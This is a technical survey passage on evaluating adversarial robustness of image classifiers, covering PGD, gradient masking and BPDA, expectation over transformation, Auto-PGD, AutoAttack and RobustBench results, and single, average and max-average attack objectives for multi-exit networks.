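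A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof about the whole ball, and researchers have such proofs for few networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its developers had reported 96.38% under attack. Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, AutoAttack, lowered that to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%.

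Without such a proof, two networks with nearly the same PGD result may differ widely in robustness. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD on two CIFAR-10 networks and measured robust accuracies of 57.07% and 57.00%. Under the full AutoAttack, the first network's accuracy fell to 43.48% and the second's only to 53.42%.

Fox and colleagues used untargeted PGD to attack two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA, on part of VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision answered less accurately than LLaVA before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, especially at larger perturbation bounds. The experiment shows that small changes to an image can make both models less accurate. The smaller loss might mean that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust, or only that this attack works less well on it.

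### The argument that PGD is enough

Mądry and colleagues hoped that a PGD result would show more than an upper limit on robustness. They argued that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network trained to withstand it will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

The first premise in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" is that PGD finds about equally high losses wherever it starts. The paper tests this on five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

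The second premise is that these runs end in different places. If they all climbed the same peak, equal losses would say little about the rest of the ball. Mądry and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of end points and found it close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, that distance is about

$$\epsilon\sqrt{2d/3}$$

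or 1.42 for a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees, as they would be for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks will not find much higher peaks in the loss. They also expected real attackers to use gradients, because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning does. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if an attacker with a realistic amount of computation cannot break it, even if an all-powerful one could.

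They tested the conjecture by attacking their PGD-trained networks in other ways. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps and 46.8% under 30 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss. Adversarial examples made on other networks never brought accuracy below 64.2%. On MNIST, the strongest attack was PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which left accuracy at 89.3%. With 40 steps and a single start, accuracy was 92.7% under targeted PGD, 93.2% under untargeted PGD and 94.0% under the Carlini-Wagner loss.

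These experiments are good evidence that restarting PGD on such networks soon stops helping. They can't rule out rare high peaks in the loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If 100,000 random starts all miss a peak, PGD probably reaches it from fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points. But in the ball around a CIFAR-10 image, that fraction still amounts to about $10^{3775}$ images.

Similar losses also don't guarantee the same classification, which is how 20 restarts could lower accuracy on MNIST by almost three percentage points.

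The conjecture also covers only attackers who use gradients, and that restriction mattered on MNIST. When Croce and Hein tested the network from Mądry and colleagues, their two gradient-based versions of PGD each reduced its accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%. The network's first layer may explain the difference. Mądry and colleagues found that training had reduced this layer to three filters that output zero for any pixel value below a threshold. The gradient through the filter is also zero below that threshold, so a sign step may leave the pixel unchanged even if a larger change would cross the threshold and affect the prediction.

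The argument has held up better on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced the accuracy of the public network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%, three points below the reported 47.04%.

### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that leads towards higher loss. A network can lack such a gradient and still have adversarial examples, a condition called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine learning conference ICLR, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence had set for the attacker.

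Gradients can "shatter" when a defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not above 0.7. A small change, such as from 0.66 to 0.67, usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

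Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real network, including the awkward operation. The backward pass replaces that operation with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding with $l$ levels, they replaced the jump at level $k$ with the ramp

$$\min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

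whose slope tells the attacker which way to move the pixel. The defence's makers had designed an attack of their own for the encoded images, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$, or 80% if they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues give for ordinary adversarial training, so the encoding made the network easier to fool.

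BPDA is even simpler against a defence that cleans the image before classification, for instance by JPEG compression. The cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. This approximation is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples.

Gradients can also vanish or explode during backpropagation when a defense uses a long chain of computations. PixelDefend uses such a chain to search near each image for a more typical one, which it classifies instead. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

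Large logits have the same effect, as in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD barely lowered its accuracy until they divided the logits by a constant. The attack then succeeded far more often, even though the division does not change the predicted class for any image.

### Checks for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of its gradients:

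- A single-step attack fools more images than an iterative one. The iterative attack is then probably stuck at a poor local maximum.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could have used the same method, so the white-box attack was not the best available.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace a cat with a dog.
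- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 points per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger bound doesn't increase the success rate, although the larger ball contains everything in the smaller one.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack used by the defence's developers reduced it only to 80%.

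An attack can raise accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it classified 90.3% of unaltered images correctly but 95.1% of images altered by FGSM. The network had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. Seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

Athalye and colleagues warn that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues passed all five checks, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure.

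The path of the attack provides more information but is harder to interpret. Durgule recorded every step of PGD-20 on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. One network had normal training and the others had adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The final accuracies under PGD-20 with three restarts were:

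| Training | Unaltered images | Attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Attack at $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule found that the average loss rose along nearly the same curve for both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, and concluded that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the curves come from attacks at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only about two points, but Durgule compares them with the 60-point gap at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

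Gradients that change direction quickly are not enough to show that a network is masking them. Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.198 for the more robust one.

### Averaging over a random network

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an image. One that Athalye and colleagues broke resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, giving about 12,500 combinations of size and position. A gradient computed for one combination may be wrong for another, so an adversarial example that works in one run can fail when the network classifies it again.

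The solution is to attack the average. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the expected loss, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y)$$

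At each step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, computes a gradient for each and takes the sign of their average. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is $+1$ in 60% of draws and $-1$ in the other 40%. A step based on one draw moves the pixel in the wrong direction 40% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the wrong sign only about 13% of the time, but requires 20 times as many gradient computations.

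The random resizing defence kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations. They thought that attacking many more would be "computationally impossible", but EOT only needs a sample of them at each step. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an image as fooling the network only if it was misclassified ten times out of ten.

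Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step when they test networks that make random choices. In their test, a defence by Yang and colleagues that included adversarial training had an accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%. They found that the cross-entropy loss worked best here. With this loss, the attack keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the predicted label has changed, so the network's random choice in the next run is less likely to undo the attack.

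### Auto-PGD

Even with good gradients, PGD's result depends on its step size. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the user chooses only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball, to explore widely, and halves the step when progress slows.

Each update also carries over part of the previous movement, a technique known as momentum. With $\alpha_t$ as the current step size,

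$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^t + \alpha_t \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line moves three quarters of the way to that step's endpoint and adds a quarter of the previous update. This makes the first, very large steps less erratic.

APGD decides whether to halve its step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early stages last longest. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image it has found. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, halving at each of the first seven checkpoints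 would reduce the step size from 16/255 to 0.125/255, small enough for the attack to settle on a peak that a fixed step would keep jumping over.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack 100 steps and five starts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had defences that mask gradients. On those, a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best because it acts as a partly informed random search.

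On average, however, APGD was only slightly stronger than fixed-step PGD. With the cross-entropy loss, it reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Changing APGD's loss made a much larger difference, reducing the average to 48.53%.

That loss is the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR). If $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits,

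$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin between the true class's logit and the largest other logit, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. Dividing by another difference of logits removes the effect of the logits' scale. If cat, dog and horse have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the image shows a cat, the DLR loss is $-0.5$. With logits of 2,000, 1,000 and 0, it is still $-0.5$, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The DLR loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

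Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is stronger than PGD. Their version of PGD, which stops when it returns to an earlier image, did better than APGD on five of seven CIFAR networks when both had 500 steps per image. At least one of these comparisons looks unreliable. They report 69.35% for a network by Carmon and colleagues under five runs of APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with a single 100-step run, and five runs should not do worse than one. Doldo and colleagues' own PGD result of 62.02% is almost the same as Croce and Hein's APGD figure, so the two attacks seem about equally strong on this network.

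Stopping PGD once it cycles through the same points can save many steps, but the saving varies between networks. Doldo and colleagues tested this on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, with up to 1,000 steps per image. On one ImageNet network, PGD left 58.15% accuracy with or without early stopping, but early stopping cut the total number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. On two CIFAR-100 networks, it saved less than 2% of the steps, because most of the surviving images used all 1,000. A cycle does not prove that the ball around an image contains no adversarial example, so the measured accuracy is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

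Doldo and colleagues also used the saved steps to restart PGD from a random point after each cycle. The restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points, which fits Mądry and colleagues' claim that PGD finds similar losses from every start. On the Carmon network, restarts lowered accuracy from 62.02% to 61.92%, while AutoAttack's combination of different attacks lowered it much further, to 59.53%.

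### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a target class, again with nine targets. It succeeds if that change fits inside the ball.
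4. Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, passing on only the images that the network still classifies correctly. Since one success is enough, this gives the same result as running all four on every image, but takes less computation. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the first attack leaves 4,475 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, and the remaining attacks, which take more computation, reduce this to 4,404. Every attack in the set works with a single vector of class scores, so researchers must adapt AutoAttack for networks with several exits.

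The four attacks fail on different networks, as four of Croce and Hein's results show. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, with each attack run separately on the full test set:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
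| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The network by Atzmon and colleagues has very large logits, which cause the attack using the cross-entropy loss to fail but none of the other attacks. The network by Xiao and colleagues has outputs that jump as the image changes. Its accuracy under FAB is 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so FAB did not fool it once, while Square Attack, which uses random search, worked well.

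Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it reduced accuracy below the figure in the network's original paper, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of the accuracy under an attack that had used 180 restarts.

The accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper limit on robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts on the network by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half of AutoAttack's result. They recommend using AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and adding attacks designed for the specific defence.

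Agreement among the four attacks is some evidence against masking, particularly when Square Attack fools no additional images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that takes little compute and reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In that test, FAB and Square Attack fooled no images that APGD had missed. Some researchers leave FAB out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does so because FAB was much less effective on the networks it tests. Dropping an attack cannot lower the measured accuracy, so a network tested without FAB may look better than it should when compared with one that faced all four attacks.

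### Current robust accuracies

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but replaces that figure when someone finds a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 networks in RobustBench's four main rankings. Average robust accuracy was 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 32.12% for the 38 CIFAR-100 networks, both with a perturbation bound of 8/255. It was 46.69% for 30 ImageNet networks, with a smaller bound of 4/255.

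As of April 2026, the leading network on CIFAR-10 classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. The leading network was very large, had trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly.

MeanSparse shows why a fixed set of attacks is not enough to measure robustness. It modifies a trained network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. When it was applied to the leading network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%. Bunzel ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and so lists MeanSparse as the most robust. But when researchers used APGD with BPDA to get around the added operation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without it. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, MeanSparse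 similarly fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% that the original network keeps under the best known attack on it.

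## Attacking one exit, all exits on average, or the best of several single attacks

In a network with $N$ exits, let $L_i(x')$ be the cross-entropy loss of exit $i$ on an altered image $x'$, and let $B$ again be the set of allowed images. An attack form is a rule for turning the $N$ losses into one objective. An attacker can use PGD, Auto-PGD or another gradient-based algorithm to maximize the same objective.

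### Single, average and max-average attacks

Hu and colleagues defined three attack forms in *Triple Wins*. A single attack raises the loss of one exit $i$ and ignores the others:

$$x_{\text{single},i} = \arg\max_{x' \in B} L_i(x')$$

An average attack raises the mean loss of all exits, written here as $M$:

$$x_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{x' \in B} M(x'), \qquad M(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(x')$$

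A max-average attack makes a single attack on each exit in turn. This gives $N$ finished adversarial examples, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest mean loss:

$$x_{\text{max-avg}} = x_{\text{single},i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i M(x_{\text{single},i})$$

If `PGD(F, x)` stands for a run of PGD that starts near $x$ and raises the function $F$, the three forms are:

```
single(i, x):
    return PGD(L_i, x)

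average(x):
    return PGD((L_1 + ... + L_N) / N, x)

max_average(x):
    for i = 1 to N:
        x_i = PGD(L_i, x)
        m_i = (L_1(x_i) + ... + L_N(x_i)) / N
    return the x_i with the largest m_i
```

*NEO-KD* writes the formulas with absolute value bars around each loss. The bars don't affect cross-entropy, which is never negative, but they would do harm with the DLR loss, which is negative when an exit classifies the image correctly. Raising its absolute value could then strengthen the correct classification.

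The mean of the exits' losses also differs from the loss of their mean prediction. If two exits give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their losses are 0.11 and 4.61, which average 2.36. The mean probability is 0.455, which gives a loss of only 0.79. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) discusses both objectives for a defender who picks one of several classifiers at random. The gradient of either objective is a sum of the individual classifiers' gradients with positive weights. The average attack uses the mean of the losses, even against a network whose prediction is the average of several exits' outputs.

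### An example with two exits

Suppose an image has two pixel values and a network has two exits. Everywhere in the ball, the gradient of $L_1$ is $(3, -1)$ and the gradient of $L_2$ is $(-1, 3)$, so raising the first value raises the loss at exit 1 and lowers it at exit 2, while raising the second value does the opposite. Both losses start at 1.0, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The image is far enough from the ends of the pixel range that only the ball limits the attack.

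A single attack on exit 1 follows the signs of that exit's gradient, $(3, -1)$, and changes the image by $(+0.1, -0.1)$. The loss at exit 1 rises by $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, and the loss at exit 2 falls by $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$. The average attack follows the signs of the mean gradient, $(1, 1)$, and changes the image by $(+0.1, +0.1)$. Each loss then rises by $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$.

| Attack | Change to the image | Loss at exit 1 | Loss at exit 2 | Mean loss |
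|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Single, exit 1 | (+0.1, −0.1) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Single, exit 2 | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Average | (+0.1, +0.1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Which attack does more damage depends on how close the exits are to a mistake. If an exit fails once its loss rises by 0.15, the average attack fools both exits and a single attack fools only its target. If the loss must rise by 0.3, the average attack fools neither exit, while a single attack still fools one. Max-average can return either single attack because both have the same mean loss, so it fools one exit at either threshold.

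Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the angle between two linear classifiers from 0 to 180 degrees. They compared PGD on the mean loss with ARC, an attack by Dbouk and colleagues that goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the error of the whole set. Neither attack was better at every angle. PGD on the mean loss could fail to fool either classifier when it was possible to fool one, while ARC could fool one and miss a small region of inputs that would have fooled both.

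### Random weights and chosen subsets

The single and average attacks both maximise a weighted sum of the losses,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(x'), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

A single attack gives one exit a weight of 1 and the rest 0, and the average attack gives each of the $N$ exits a weight of $1/N$. Hu and colleagues also tried an attack that draws the weights at random.

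In the two-exit example, weights of $w$ and $1 - w$ give the combined gradient $(4w - 1,\; 3 - 4w)$. Both entries are positive for any $w$ between 1/4 and 3/4, so the attack ends at the same image as the average attack. Above 3/4 it matches the single attack on exit 1, and below 1/4 the single attack on exit 2. If the attacker draws one $w$ per image, uniformly between 0 and 1, half of the draws give the average attack and a quarter give each single attack.

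Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, objected that the three standard forms target either one exit or all of them and nothing in between. Their partial attack lets the attacker choose any non-empty set $E$ of exits and raise the mean loss over that set:

$$x_{\text{partial},E} = \arg\max_{x' \in B} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} L_i(x')$$

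This is a single attack if $E$ contains one exit and the average attack if $E$ contains all of them. There are $2^N - 1$ possible sets: 3 for two exits, 15 for four and 127 for seven. The best set depends on which exits the defender uses to answer. A max-average attack may keep the attack on exit 1 for one image and the attack on exit 4 for the next, so it is not a partial attack on any fixed set.

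### The cost of each form

Because the exits share their layers, one forward pass through the whole network gives all $N$ losses, and one backward pass gives the gradient of any weighted sum of them. An average attack on $N$ exits therefore does not take $N$ times as much computation as an attack on one. With $T$ steps, it needs $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes through the full network, including the small classifiers at the exits. Using random weights adds almost no computation.

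A single attack on exit $i$ needs only the blocks up to that exit, so attacking an early exit takes less computation than attacking a later one. A partial attack needs the blocks up to the deepest exit it targets.

Max-average runs all $N$ single attacks, then one full forward pass on each of the $N$ results to compare their mean losses. If four exits divide the network into equal quarters, the four single attacks take $0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5$ times as much compute as the average attack. For $N$ equally spaced exits, the factor is $(N + 1)/2$. If the code runs the whole network at every step, even to attack an early exit, the factor rises to $N$.

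Xu and colleagues timed both attacks on a ResNet-18, a common image network, with four exits. With PGD-20, max-average took 13.5 milliseconds per image and one partial attack took 3.9, so max-average took about 3.5 times as long. With PGD-100, the times were 114 and 14 milliseconds, and max-average took about eight times as long. Running four single attacks instead of one doesn't explain a gap that large, so these timings are only a rough guide.

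### What max-average selects

In the max-average attack, the attacker runs the single attacks to completion, then picks the result with the highest average loss across all exits. No PGD step follows the gradient of that average or of the largest loss among the exits.

Suppose a network with three exits separates two classes. An exit is then wrong if its probability for the true class is below one half, which means a loss above 0.69. The three single attacks on some image might end with these losses:

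| Exit attacked | Loss at exit 1 | Loss at exit 2 | Loss at exit 3 | Mean loss | Exits fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2 and 3 |

Max-average keeps the attack on exit 2 because that attack has the highest mean loss, although the attack on exit 1 produced the largest single loss. If the network then takes its prediction from exit 1, it classifies the image correctly, and the attacker has discarded the only one of the three images that would have fooled it. Xu and colleagues likewise point out in the supplement to their paper that max-average does not always pick the single attack that lowers accuracy most.

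### Why the average attack reaches a higher mean loss

With exact optimisation, the average attack's mean loss is never below max-average's. Let $S$ be the set of the $N$ finished single attacks. Each of them is an allowed image, so $S$ is a subset of $B$, and the maximum of a function over a subset cannot exceed its maximum over the whole set:

$$M(x_{\text{max-avg}}) = \max_{x' \in S} M(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B} M(x') = M(x_{\text{avg}})$$

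In the two-exit example, the two sides are 1.0 and 1.2. In general, the sides are equal only if one of the single attacks also maximises the mean, for instance if the gradients are constant and have the same signs at every exit.

The proof requires exact optimisation only for the average attack. The inequality would still hold if the single attacks were poor, or if the attacker replaced them with random images from $B$.

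If the single attacks are exact too, max-average reaches at least $1/N$ of the average attack's mean loss. Let $L^*$ be the highest loss that any exit can reach in $B$. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the single attack that reaches $L^*$ has a mean loss of at least $L^*/N$, and max-average does at least as well. The average attack's mean loss is at most $L^*$, because no exit's loss can exceed $L^*$.

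### Why max-average may still fool more images

PGD does not find exact maxima. An average attack with one start runs PGD once, while max-average runs it $N$ times on different objectives and keeps the best result. Suppose every run had an independent 40% chance of ending at an image that fools the network, and that the mean loss reliably identified such an image. One average attack would then succeed 40% of the time, and the best of four single attacks would succeed 87% of the time. Part of max-average's strength may therefore come from its extra runs, so a fair comparison gives the average attack $N$ random starts too.

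An attacker can also make the inequality hold in practice by running the average attack once more from max-average's result and keeping the image with the highest mean loss, including the starting image. The mean loss is then at least as high as max-average's.

Extra starts don't help when the objective is the problem, because a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors. The two-exit example shows that this happens even with exact optimisation. If an exit fails only at a rise of 0.3, the average attack has a higher mean loss than max-average (1.2 compared with 1.0), but it fools neither exit, while max-average fools one.

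An attacker who considers every exit equally likely to answer would ideally maximise the share of exits that are wrong. This share is the mean of the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that averaging the zero-one loss is the correct objective against a randomly chosen classifier, but averaging cross-entropy is not. However, the zero-one loss is flat except where the answer changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't maximise it.

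Results also depend on how success is defined. When *NEO-KD* adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack and two versions of Auto-PGD to several exits, it treats an image as adversarial only if it misleads every exit. By that test, no attack can succeed in the two-exit example if each exit fails at a rise of 0.3. Fooling both exits would take a total rise of 0.6, but a change of $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ gives a total of $2(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$, which is at most 0.4. An attack program that returned the original image after such a failure would discard an altered image that fools one exit.

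### How an exit that is already wrong can dominate the mean

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the mean loss through an exit that it has already fooled. With two exits and two classes again, if exit 1's probability for the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss rises from 4.61 to 9.21. This adds 2.30 to the mean, although exit 1 was already wrong. If exit 2's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, its answer changes from right to wrong, but this adds only 0.20 to the mean. An average attack that could make only one of these changes would make the first.

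The same imbalance affects each step of PGD. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. This is $-0.99$ at an exit where $p_y$ has already fallen to 0.01, and $-0.01$ at an exit where $p_y$ is still 0.99. If a change to the image moves the logits of both exits equally, the fooled exit contributes 99 times as much to the mean gradient as the exit the attacker still needs to fool.

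*TREND* (2020), a paper on sets of separate networks, calls this kind of imbalance "gradient domination" and reports that it is worst when the attack is weak. One of the paper's remedies changes a pixel value only when all the networks' gradients agree on the direction. In the two-exit example, the gradients disagree on both values, so this attack would leave the image unchanged.

An exit with a much larger gradient can dominate the average attack. If the gradient at exit 1 in the example is four times as large, $(12, -4)$, and the gradient at exit 2 is still $(-1, 3)$, the mean gradient is $(5.5, -0.5)$, which has the same signs as the gradient at exit 1. The average attack therefore changes the image by $(+0.1, -0.1)$, as a single attack on exit 1 would. The losses become 2.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 1.6. A change of $(+0.1, +0.1)$ would give losses of 1.8 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.5. The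 average attack correctly maximizes the mean loss, but if each exit is fooled once its loss rises by 0.15, it fools only exit 1, while the other change would fool both exits.

The exits that dominate these attacks vary by network. In *NEO-KD*'s experiments, adversarial examples made for later exits generally had a higher total loss over all exits than those made for earlier ones. The paper concludes that both average and max-average attacks concentrate on the later exits, and gives this as the reason later exits are sometimes less accurate under attack than earlier ones.

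An attacker can avoid the problem by no longer counting an exit once it is wrong. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, do this with a "reverse hinge loss". For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the loss is

$$\max\{\,y(w \cdot x' + b),\; 0\,\}$$

Each classifier's loss is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, and the attacker lowers a weighted sum of these losses. A fooled classifier contributes no gradient, so the remaining steps work on the others. If those steps make the fooled classifier right again, its loss becomes positive and it contributes to the gradient again. For linear classifiers the sum is convex, so PGD can get as close to its minimum as the attacker wants. That minimum is zero if some image in the ball fools every classifier. For deep networks, PGD may not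 get close to the minimum, because the losses are not convex in the image.

### Raising the largest loss or the smallest

Instead of averaging, an attacker could try to make the largest exit loss as large as possible. The order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so

$$\max_{x' \in B} \max_i L_i(x') = \max_i \max_{x' \in B} L_i(x')$$

The right-hand side amounts to attacking each exit separately and keeping the attack that raised its own target's loss the most. This takes about as much computation as max-average and differs only in how it ranks the results. In the table of three single attacks, it would keep the attack on exit 1, with its loss of 5.0. This objective suits an attacker who needs any one exit to be wrong, but it does nothing to fool the other exits.

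Raising the smallest loss has the opposite aim:

$$\max_{x' \in B} \min_i L_i(x')$$

If the smallest loss across the exits is high enough to mean a wrong answer, every exit is wrong, so the network is wrong whichever exit it uses. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 always means an error, so maximising the smallest loss exactly finds an image that every exit misclassifies whenever one exists. With more classes, cross-entropy no longer separates right answers from wrong ones as cleanly, but the logit margin does.

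In the original two-exit example, the smaller of the two losses can reach at most 1.2, and the average attack already achieves this. The two attacks differ when exit 1's gradient is four times as large. Changing the image by about $(+0.054, +0.1)$ then raises both losses by 0.246, which fools both exits if a rise of 0.15 is enough to fool each one. The average attack fools only exit 1. The changed image is not at a corner of the ball, because moving its first value in either direction would lower one of the losses.

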